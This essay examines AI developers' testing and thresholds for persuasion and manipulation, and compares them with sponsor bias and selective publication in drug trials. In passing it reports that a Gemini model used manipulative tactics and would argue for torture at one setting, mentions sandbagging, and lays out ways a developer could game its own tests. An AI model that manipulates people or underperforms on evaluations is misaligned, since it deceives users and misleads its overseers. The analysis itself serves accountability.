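The odds of changing someone's mind doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.4. The new model could be slightly less persuasive than the old one, or it could have more than four times the odds of changing someone's mind. Google was right that it had not shown an increase, and FAR.AI was right that the best single estimate was a large increase. But neither result is strong evidence, because chance can easily double a number as small as 10.

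Google would need about 520 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The extra 640 participants would cost about £2,600, at £4 each for a 20-minute session.

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold and, in the body of the report but not the summary, that it used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor. Readers would not have learned from the report that the model would argue for torture or human trafficking in most cases at one of its ordinary settings, or that two rival models almost never did. Google disclosed the increase in manipulative tactics but gave readers no way to judge how serious it was.

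### Reasons for the gaps

Cost can explain why a company runs a small test or none at all, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out results the company has already paid for. Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, but its chart shows results only for the final one, which is understandable because that is the version people use. Results for the others would still be informative, because FAR.AI found that the rate of harmful persuasion attempts rose and fell sharply from one Gemini Pro release to the next.

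The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the most effective prompts and the transcripts of successful manipulation. It hardly applies to scores, because knowing that a model changed the minds of 12% of participants doesn't help anyone run a better scam.

The lack of an agreed method is a more convincing explanation. Google calls its manipulation threshold and risk assessment exploratory, OpenAI had doubts about its own tests, and Anthropic's models have become too capable for its tests. A company may reasonably fear that journalists will treat a doubtful number as fact, but it can publish its doubts alongside the number, as Anthropic did. Even an imperfect test can show a trend if the company runs it on every model.

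The remaining possibility is selective reporting, in which a company decides what to publish after seeing the results. There is some published evidence against this. Anthropic reported a score in its threshold range, Google reported an increase in manipulative tactics, and OpenAI reported that its models' arguments were more persuasive than most human ones. OpenAI also announced that it would stop testing for persuasion before release, and its ChangeMyView scores had stayed about the same for several models, with no sign that the next one was about to cross a threshold.

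However, none of these unflattering results required the company to hold back a release. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated "medium", Google's model was below its threshold, and Anthropic called its result inconclusive. A company could produce a record like this by publishing everything, if its models were below its thresholds, or by publishing only results that didn't require it to hold back a release.

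A record of developers' persuasion tests, including unpublished ones, could help researchers detect publication bias. Each developer would log every test before running it, with the model version, design, number of participants and planned analysis. Afterwards it would add the result, or the reason for abandoning the test. Researchers have detected this bias in drug trials by comparing published results with fuller records of this kind.

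Suppose that a developer's log lists 20 tests, of which 12 had reassuring results and 8 had worrying ones. The developer published half of them:

| Result | Tests run | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 12 | 9 |
| Worrying | 8 | 1 |

Someone who saw only the published tests would think 90% of the results were reassuring, when the true figure is 60%. If the developer had chosen which ten tests to publish without regard to the results, there would have been only about a 1% chance that at most one of them was worrying.

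Each innocent reason for not publishing tests would lead to a different pattern of omissions. If cost were the reason, the missing tests would mostly be expensive ones that the company never finished. If the company feared misuse, it would withhold transcripts but not scores. If it distrusted its methods, it would abandon tests with reassuring results about as often as tests with worrying ones, and often before it had seen any results. Distrust would be a less convincing explanation if the company repeatedly found fault with a method only after a high score.

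The log would have to include small pilot studies. Otherwise, a developer could try a test informally and register it only if the result looked good. Outsiders would also need to be able to check that the log was complete and that the developer couldn't redact important entries from it. Checking would be easiest for experiments with people, because recruitment websites keep their own records of who paid for a study and how many people took part. A simulated test like Anthropic's can run entirely on the developer's computers, so outsiders would have to rely on the company's records to know it had happened.

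## Where the thresholds are set and who sets them

A developer's safety framework determines which test results should delay a release, so even a complete log of the tests would not be enough to identify them. OpenAI once had four levels of persuasion risk and now has none. Google has one provisional threshold and Anthropic has two, while Meta and xAI have none. Each company wrote its own framework, although rules in Europe and California now influence what it contains.

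### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own (OpenAI, 2023). The company reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a polished podcast, is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could produce it at almost no cost. It therefore defined most of its risk levels for persuasion by the kind of human persuasion a model could match.

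| Level | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's reasoning | Release allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact | Yes |
| Medium | Like typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | Yes |
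| High | Like "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | No |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A superhuman threat that could help someone control states or extract secrets | No, and further development must stop |

OpenAI decided whether to release a model based on its rating with safeguards on. It also promised to rate each model without safeguards, including versions trained specifically for misuse, to learn the worst case. A model rated "high" without safeguards could still be released if refusals and other measures lowered its rating to "medium".

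The step from "medium" to "high" is large, going from a random stranger to a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define. It could mean a party leader, a popular broadcaster or the founder of a protest movement. Researchers could hardly use such people as a human baseline, because there are very few of them and much of their influence comes from fame and organisation, which a 14-minute chat with a stranger leaves out. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them as research progressed.

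### The five criteria of April 2025

Instead of refining the persuasion levels, OpenAI removed them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw partly on a similar list by Meta:

- **Plausible:** There is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
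- **Severe:** The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. Persuasion meets two of the five fairly easily. A model that talked large numbers of people out of a vaccine during an epidemic would be a plausible path to thousands of deaths. The risk also counts as new, because the criterion for newness includes cost, and in 2021 nobody could hold a million tailored conversations cheaply.

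The severity criterion is harder for persuasion to meet. A fraud that took $1,000 from each victim would need 200 million victims to cause $200 billion in damage, and a manipulated election might cause no deaths and no loss that anyone could price. Persuasion also does badly on measurability, because an experiment can show precisely how far a model moves opinions but not how much harm would follow. Opinions usually change over months or years, so the harm is rarely instantaneous.

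On a natural reading, persuasion fails OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so they explain the decision without independently supporting it. A framework that counted damage to elections as severe harm would probably have kept persuasion. OpenAI also seems to have applied the criteria flexibly elsewhere. It tracks AI self-improvement because faster progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", even though harm that is hard to predict is also hard to measure in advance.

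The criteria do not explain why OpenAI left persuasion off its second list, Research Categories, which covers capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, moved from the tracked list, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. OpenAI promised to develop better tests for everything on the list and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. Adding persuasion would not have held back any product. OpenAI said only that it continues to study models' persuasive abilities, which is a weaker promise because it does not commit to publishing. Persuasion remains on the list only as the social engineering that a model might need to carry out a long cyberattack by itself.

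### What European and Californian rules require

Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The first draft, in November 2024, listed "persuasion and manipulation" among the systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, cut the list to four risks and renamed this one "harmful manipulation", with persuasion as only one possible means. The new wording makes it easier for a developer to argue that a model can be very persuasive without being dangerous.

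METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for what a developer might write to follow the Code. In METR's reading, harmful manipulation includes influence on either large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so a model that could persuade a single minister to start a war might qualify. For each risk, the developer has to define tiers of capability, including at least one beyond what its models can do now. It also has to describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when its models will reach that tier.

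The Code requires developers to set clear, measurable thresholds, leave a margin for error, and explain why the thresholds keep the risk acceptable, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. But METR points out that developers choose the tiers. The Code therefore requires a company to have a position on manipulation but lets it decide how much manipulative ability is too much.

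California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, barely covers persuasion. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Swaying an election is not on this list. The serious crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretences, so a model that ran a very large fraud by itself could fall under the law. At $1,000 per victim, though, it would have to deceive a million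 people in one incident. If a human fraudster supervised the same scheme, it probably wouldn't count.

SB 53 could still affect persuasion indirectly. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it. If a developer included promises about manipulation in that framework, falsely claiming to have kept them might break the law. That would make the promises more credible, but it would also give cautious developers a reason to promise little.

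### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for regulators

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's published framework under both sets of rules. Its examples of harmful manipulation include influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other three risks it covers. Manipulation has no tiers, only a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

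This appears to fall short of the Code, if METR is right that developers must define at least one tier beyond their models' current abilities. However, the public document only summarizes OpenAI's framework for the EU, so the company may have given regulators more detail.

For other risks, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution, because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. The same approach would be valuable for persuasion, where results are often uncertain, but it can't work without a threshold.

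Anthropic also has two policies. It announced one of them, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, ahead of SB 53. The announcement listed the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI sabotage and loss of control, but did not mention manipulation. In July 2026, the company's transparency page included harmful manipulation among the framework's risks, so Anthropic either added it in the meantime or left it out of the announcement.

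By March 2026, the framework had two manipulation tiers, which the Future of Life Institute describes as "still exploratory". The lower tier covers models that help someone build the infrastructure for an influence campaign, and the upper tier covers models that run the campaign themselves and adapt their techniques as they go. If a model reaches either tier, Anthropic has to argue that it is safe enough, but the model is not automatically barred from release.

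These tiers describe an operation, so they reveal little about how convincing a model is in conversation, but they are fairly concrete. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign, and outside evaluators agreed, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. But Mythos 5.1 later scored in the range of the upper tier, and Anthropic, which had written the threshold and designed the test, called the result inconclusive. Under OpenAI's cautious rule, a developer that couldn't rule out the upper tier might have treated the model as having reached it.

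Anthropic's older, voluntary policy has no manipulation threshold. It covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, as Anthropic explains on the same page. The company's plan for regulating the whole industry also leaves out manipulation. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers should have to test for four catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the risks as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development.

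OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their voluntary policies can go further than the law. But those policies leave out manipulation, which both companies cover only in the documents they wrote for regulators. This suggests that the EU Code is the main reason they cover it. It also suggests that neither company considers manipulation as serious as the risks in its own policy, which may be an honest judgment.

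### Google's exploratory level

Google includes manipulation in its main policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" during its interactions with people, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Harm is additional if it would not have happened without generative AI. Google labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially.

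The definition sets no numerical threshold, and Google decides which contexts are high-stakes, how much change is substantial and what counts as severe. Because the definition refers to beliefs *and* behaviour, a model that changed many opinions but few actions might not qualify.

Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level to get early warning. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If the company decides that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response "may include updating the alert threshold".

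Suppose Google had set the alert at 10 points of opinion change and a new model scored 12. Google might find that people's opinions soon drifted back and raise the alert to 15. This would be sensible if 10 had been low enough to cause false alarms. But if the next model scored 16 and Google raised the alert to 20, the threshold would just be rising with the models' scores. Outsiders could distinguish a justified correction from this pattern only if Google published the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change. The framework also allows Google to change its alerts when models improve faster than expected, so Google can lower them as well as raise them.

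The April 2026 version added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. A model that could swing a local referendum might therefore fall below all of Google's thresholds.

If a model reached the critical level, Google would prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body would have to approve it before release. That body may consider whether rivals already sell models with the same ability and weaker safeguards, because one more such model would add little risk. If several companies' models are about equally persuasive, this reasoning could excuse almost all of them, since each company can point to the others.

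### Meta and xAI

Neither Meta nor xAI has a threshold for manipulation, judging by the Future of Life Institute's summaries. Meta's framework, updated in April 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Like OpenAI, Meta considers only harms that are new and either instantaneous or irremediable. xAI's August 2025 framework defines catastrophic misuse as an event that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

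Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, which fits the idea that the Code leads companies to write about manipulation. But xAI signed the Code's safety chapter that summer, so signing evidently doesn't guarantee that a company's public framework will cover manipulation.

### A model that beats professional canvassers

The 2026 finding that AI can out-persuade professional canvassers is a good test of these frameworks. The table shows what a developer would have to do under each one if it learned before release that its new model could do this.

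| Framework | Required response | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | None if the model is "medium", no release if it is "high" | Whether the model resembles a "country-wide change agent" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Whether to start tracking persuasion again |
| OpenAI's policy for regulators | Probably monitoring after release | How much risk is acceptable |
| Google, April 2026 | A safety case if the model is at the critical level | Which contexts are high-stakes, and what harm is severe |
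| Anthropic's policy for regulators | A safety argument if the model reaches a tier | Whether the evidence is conclusive |
| Meta and xAI | None | Whether to cover persuasion at all |

OpenAI's 2023 framework comes closest to requiring a decision, but the model's rating under it is still unclear. The model clearly exceeds OpenAI's description of "medium", because canvassers are more persuasive than a random person. It doesn't obviously reach "high", because a canvasser changes one mind at a time and isn't a country-wide change agent.

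A strict reader could reply that a company can run a million copies of the model at once, and that a million excellent canvassers would have the influence of a national figure. This worry is reasonable but fits the text poorly, because OpenAI had already allowed for scale at the "medium" level, which it compared to a large and very cheap workforce. That workforce was only "moderately skilled", though, and OpenAI did not say how to rate a highly skilled one. A developer that wanted to release the model could therefore call it "medium" in good faith, while a more cautious developer could call it "high".

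Even a "high" rating might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI could have trained the model to refuse political persuasion, tested it again and rated it "medium" with that safeguard in place. The safeguard would have been a real improvement, and the chance of prompting it is the strongest argument for having had the threshold.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company reviews its list of tracked capabilities periodically or when it learns "significant new information". The canvasser result might qualify, since it shows that a model can do skilled human work at a fraction of the cost. But it doesn't show that the harm would be severe or instantaneous, so OpenAI could review its list and leave it unchanged.

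Google would first have to decide whether the experiments involved high-stakes contexts. Debates about British policy might qualify, but a harmless donation of a few pence to Save the Children would not. Google could reasonably conclude that the experiments had demonstrated the ability but no harm. It could reach the same conclusion however persuasive the model became, as long as the experiments stayed harmless, which research ethics requires.

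The experiments would give Anthropic results from real people, which its own test lacked. The large immediate effect suggests that the model could win people over during a campaign, but the effect later faded, which suggests that they would not keep their new beliefs. Since the model only had to talk, the result wouldn't show whether it could run a network of fake accounts.

The EU Code would probably have the most practical effect. If a signatory's highest tier were a model that persuades better than canvassers, and a test showed that its model did, the company would have to define a higher tier, because METR reads the Code as requiring one beyond current abilities. The company would also have to explain why the risk was still acceptable. But it would define the new tier itself, and could set it high enough that the next few models would not reach it.

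When a threshold's wording is open to interpretation, it matters who interprets it. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject under the supervision of a board committee. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google could halt a release without its executives' agreement, and recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to overrule their advisers. At both companies, then, people who are also responsible for revenue may make the final decision about an ambiguous persuasion result.

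### The developers' reasons

Developers have good reasons for treating persuasion differently from weapons. Persuasion usually does harm slowly, which gives society time to respond. Google cites the "lower velocity" of manipulation and possible social defences as reasons not to adopt security measures that would seriously slow innovation. But this argument is about how strongly to protect a model from theft, and Google still recommends the same level of security as for weapons and cyberattacks.

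The harm is also spread thinly over many people. Suppose that an AI campaign persuaded one voter in 200 to switch from one candidate to the other, raising the second candidate's share by half a percentage point. That could decide a close election, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. To get the margin down to half a point, a pollster would need:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 38,400 people

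Even a poll of that size would show only that opinion had moved, not why. The voters might have used several chatbots, watched campaign advertisements and argued with their families. Investigators of a biological attack might find the attacker's chat logs and see what the model had contributed, but after an election there may be no single conversation that shows a model's influence.

These are strong reasons not to define a persuasion threshold by deaths or economic damage, but much weaker reasons to have no threshold. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, so a developer can apply it before any harm occurs. Under OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, a model is at the "high" level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, even if nobody has created one. Persuasion is in one respect easier to test, because researchers can measure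 it directly in volunteers, which they can't do with weapon-building.

A developer could, for example, set its threshold at a model that moves opinions 5 points more than trained canvassers do and keeps half of that lead after a month. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the remaining 2.5-point difference with 80% power would take about 1,570 people per group at the follow-up. A large company could easily afford a study of this size, though waiting a month could delay a release unless the developer tested an earlier version of the model.

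When a model reaches such a threshold, the developer doesn't have to cancel the release. The threshold could instead require the developer to watch for accounts that hold thousands of persuasive conversations, limit what unverified customers can do, or publish the result. This would address the best objection to such a threshold, which is that it would also apply to models that do good, for example by correcting conspiracy theories. OpenAI prefers monitoring to testing, but it could have written a tier that required monitoring. Outsiders could then at least have checked whether the company kept its promise.

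Slow harm gives society time to respond only if someone notices it, and a developer may have replaced a model several times before researchers can tell how it affected public opinion. Some caution about fixed thresholds is still fair while the science is young, and "exploratory" describes it accurately. But OpenAI published its first persuasion levels in 2023, and neither OpenAI nor Google has named a date or a finding that would end the exploratory stage.

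## What drug companies' testing of their own products shows

Drug companies run the trials that determine whether they can sell a drug, so their conflict of interest closely resembles that of AI developers. Unlike an AI developer, which sets its own thresholds and chooses which results to publish, a drug company has to satisfy a regulator that sees each trial's plan beforehand and its data afterwards. Researchers have compared the regulator's files with what the companies published, so they know much more about self-testing by drug companies than anyone knows about self-testing in AI.

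### The regulator's files and the public register

Industry pays for an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses these trials to decide whether a company can sell a drug. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes how the FDA limits a company's discretion. The company must register every trial it intends to use in its application and submit a protocol, which fixes in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. The protocol also names a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the trial succeeded. After the trial, the company reports the results of the planned analysis and gives the raw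 data to the FDA, whose own statisticians re-analyse it.

For a long time, doctors and patients saw little of drug companies' testing. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials not registered in advance. A 2007 law required registration for many trials. Under the current rules, researchers must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within a year of finishing the main measurements, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The law covers certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. It does not cover studies that only try to change behaviour, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains, so an ordinary persuasion experiment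 with a chatbot would fall outside it.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for the same trials.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as positive against the FDA's judgment | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
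| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen positive results in 48 of them (94%), but only 51% of the trials in the FDA's files were positive.

The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers compare trials that used different rating scales by converting each result into an effect size:

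effect size = (average result on the drug − average result on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so publication inflated it by about a third. The journals overstated the effects of all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. In a persuasion experiment where ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the same 0.10 increase in effect size would add 2.5 points. That is slightly more than the gap between random laypeople and professional canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

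Selective reporting could produce this result without anyone inventing data. In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, the drug had failed on the primary outcome. Two of the articles gave that result less prominence than a more favourable one, and nine left it out. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the FDA's files, so doctors who relied on the journals were right that the drugs worked but wrong about how well.

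Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. Journals also favor positive results, so the profit motive may not explain every unpublished trial. The journals are harder to blame for the 11 articles, because their authors decided which result to put first.

### Trials that favour their sponsors

The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked well (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies reported this, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The reviewers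 rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

The sponsored studies were more likely to keep patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, and the reviewers found no difference on most other standard checks of study quality. Someone relying on those checks would therefore have missed the bias. But conclusions matched results less often in the sponsored studies than in the others.

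Companies may pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work, which would be an innocent explanation for part of this pattern. It can't explain why rival companies testing the same two drugs against each other each tend to find their own drug better, since both drugs can't be better. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected such trials of drugs for schizophrenia. They removed the drugs' names and doses from 30 abstracts and asked two doctors, who did not know the sponsors, which drug came out ahead. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's drug.

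Heres and colleagues then looked for design choices that could have tilted the trials. Makers of competing drugs often allowed risperidone doses of up to 12 mg a day, although studies from the mid-1990s suggested that doses above 8 mg added side effects without working better. Olanzapine's competitors often capped its dose at 15 mg, which excluded the most effective dose, 20 mg. Including patients who had already failed to respond to the older drug would make the newer one look good, but few reports said whether the trial had excluded them. Most of these choices were subtle, and Heres and colleagues stress that they could not prove any of them had changed a result.

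Oostrom more carefully compared trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. The drug company Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded alone, but in one of three trials with other funding. Across all the psychiatric drugs in the data, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same rival without its maker's money.

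Oostrom found that unpublished trials probably explained most of this difference. The estimate was about half under one set of assumptions and about 90% under a stronger set. Observable differences in dose, trial length and patients explained only about 4%. This does not refute Heres and colleagues, because most of the trials Oostrom analysed were of antidepressants, and the effect for schizophrenia drugs alone was not statistically significant. Oostrom also compared only trials of the same pair of drugs, so the analysis excludes the effect of which rival a company chose. Companies did tend to choose weaker rivals for their own drugs.

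The pattern has continued in recent years. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, since doctors are more likely to cite successful trials.

### Switching the outcome

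A trial that measures ten unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" benefit from a useless drug, because each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Naming the primary outcome in advance prevents a company from choosing whichever outcome happened to look good, as long as someone checks the published article against the plan.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the planned and reported outcomes of every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They accepted any change that was disclosed in the article. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

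Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, far less work than running one. Getting the record corrected was harder. The researchers wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

These trials included academic as well as company research, so commercial interest can't be the only cause of switching. University researchers want striking results too. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found that 74% of the late-stage trials it checked in high-impact journals had at least one discrepancy between the results in the article and in the public register.

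### Whether the rules helped

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence for registering trials in advance. It examines 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. Before 2000, when researchers registered none of the trials in advance, 17 of 30 showed a benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000, when they registered all of them, only 2 of 25 did.

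Of those 25 trials, 12 found a benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, and the drop might have been hard to see.

However, a comparison of two periods can't isolate the effect of one rule. Companies were bringing fewer new heart drugs to approval by the later period, so the later trials may have tested weaker treatments. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out a switch to tougher comparisons, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. The trials were also public, although companies had contributed money or medicines to at least 23 of the later ones. They are therefore better evidence of how freedom to choose an outcome affects research than of how profit affects it.

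Evidence from company trials shows a similar but less dramatic pattern. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% (4 of 37, by a slightly revised count) to 47% (7 of 15). The inflation in effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. They found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

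The remaining cases show how a company can publish its data and still mislead readers. The maker of desvenlafaxine published two negative trials only as a single pooled article. The article departed from the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, and the combined result was statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the result was not significant. Readers of the article had to reach the fifth page of the results to learn that neither trial had succeeded by itself.

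Oostrom likewise found that sponsorship made less difference once journals required registration. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of neurological and psychiatric drugs before and after the 2007 law. Companies left 10 of 29 unsuccessful trials unpublished before the law and none of 6 after it. Six trials are too few to prove much, but the share of trials with results posted on the public register also rose, from 10% to 100%.

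Compliance was much worse when researchers looked beyond successful drugs. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials that should have reported results by September 2019. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial, but the researchers found no sign that it had acted. By 2022, the uncollected fines exceeded $5 billion, according to Turner and colleagues. The agency now sends warnings, including letters in October 2026 to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

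Companies were more likely than other sponsors to report results on time. After adjustment for differences between trials, their odds of doing so were about three times those of universities and similar bodies. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting. This is evidence against expecting better reporting simply from moving tests out of companies. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which would make sense if companies routinely report efficiently but deliberately withhold a few results.

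### The same choices in persuasion tests

Most of the choices that bias a drug trial have a counterpart in a persuasion test. Unlike a drug company, though, an AI developer may want to bias the result in either direction.

| Choice in a drug trial | Counterpart in a persuasion test | To make a model look safe | To make it look impressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rival drug to test against | Human baseline | Coached debaters | Random laypeople |
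| What dose to give | Elicitation | Plain instructions, refusals on | Best instructions, further training |
| Which patients to enrol | Participants and topics | People with firm opinions | People with none |
| Which outcome to put first | Beliefs, actions or money | The one that barely moved | The one that moved most |
| How big a gap counts as equal | Meaning of "on par with humans" | Generous margin above humans | Generous margin below humans |
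| Which trials to publish | Which tests to publish | Those with small effects | Those with large effects |

Drug companies in the schizophrenia trials may have made the rival's drug look worse by giving too much or too little of it. A developer can similarly make its own model look less persuasive by testing it with a single plain prompt.

Some of the schizophrenia trials aimed to show that a new drug was about as good as an old one. Heres and colleagues criticise sponsors that counted the drugs as equivalent if the new one kept just over 60% of the old one's effect. An AI developer could use the same margin in the other direction, to claim that its model is no more persuasive than canvassers. If it treated anything within 40% of the canvassers' 6.9 points as equivalent, the limit would be about 9.7 points. With a large enough study, a model that moved people 9 points would pass, even though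 it had beaten elite debaters, who moved them 8.3 points before coaching.

Choosing among outcomes is even easier for a developer that wants to find nothing. Suppose that a model really does change beliefs, petition signing and donations, and that a study has an 80% chance of detecting each effect. If the three results are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails to reach significance is:

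1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

A developer that chose its headline after seeing the results could report "no significant effect" about half the time. Results in a real study would be correlated, which would lower this figure, but a smaller study would raise it.

In medicine, preregistration addresses switched outcomes, and a complete log addresses unpublished tests. Neither prevents a weak comparison, because a company can write an unfair baseline into its protocol and then follow it. Preventing that requires someone outside the company to influence the design. For instance, the FDA recommends that companies test new antidepressants against both a placebo and the current standard treatment. The equivalent for persuasion would be to require every developer to compare its models with a neutral chat and the same fixed group of human persuaders.

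### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A company seeking approval for a drug wants to find a large effect, so a careless trial usually hurts the company. If the trial is too small or patients keep forgetting their pills, an effective drug may appear not to work. In a safety test, the same carelessness benefits an AI developer because it makes the test more likely to find no difference between the model's persuasiveness and that of humans. The FDA approves a drug only when the company has shown that it works, whereas a developer can often release a model because nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

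Reversing that burden of proof would change what the developer wants from the study. Suppose a rule allowed release only if the developer showed that its model was less than 5 points more persuasive than canvassers. Assume that the true gap was 3 points, the standard deviation was 25 points, and the study's estimate was exactly right.

| People per group | Estimated gap, with 95% range | "No significant difference from humans"? | Shown to be under 5 points? |
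|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3, from −1 to 7 | Yes | No |
| 2,450 | 3, from 1.6 to 4.4 | No | Yes |

The developer gets the more convenient answer from the small study under the usual approach, but would need the large study under the reversed rule.

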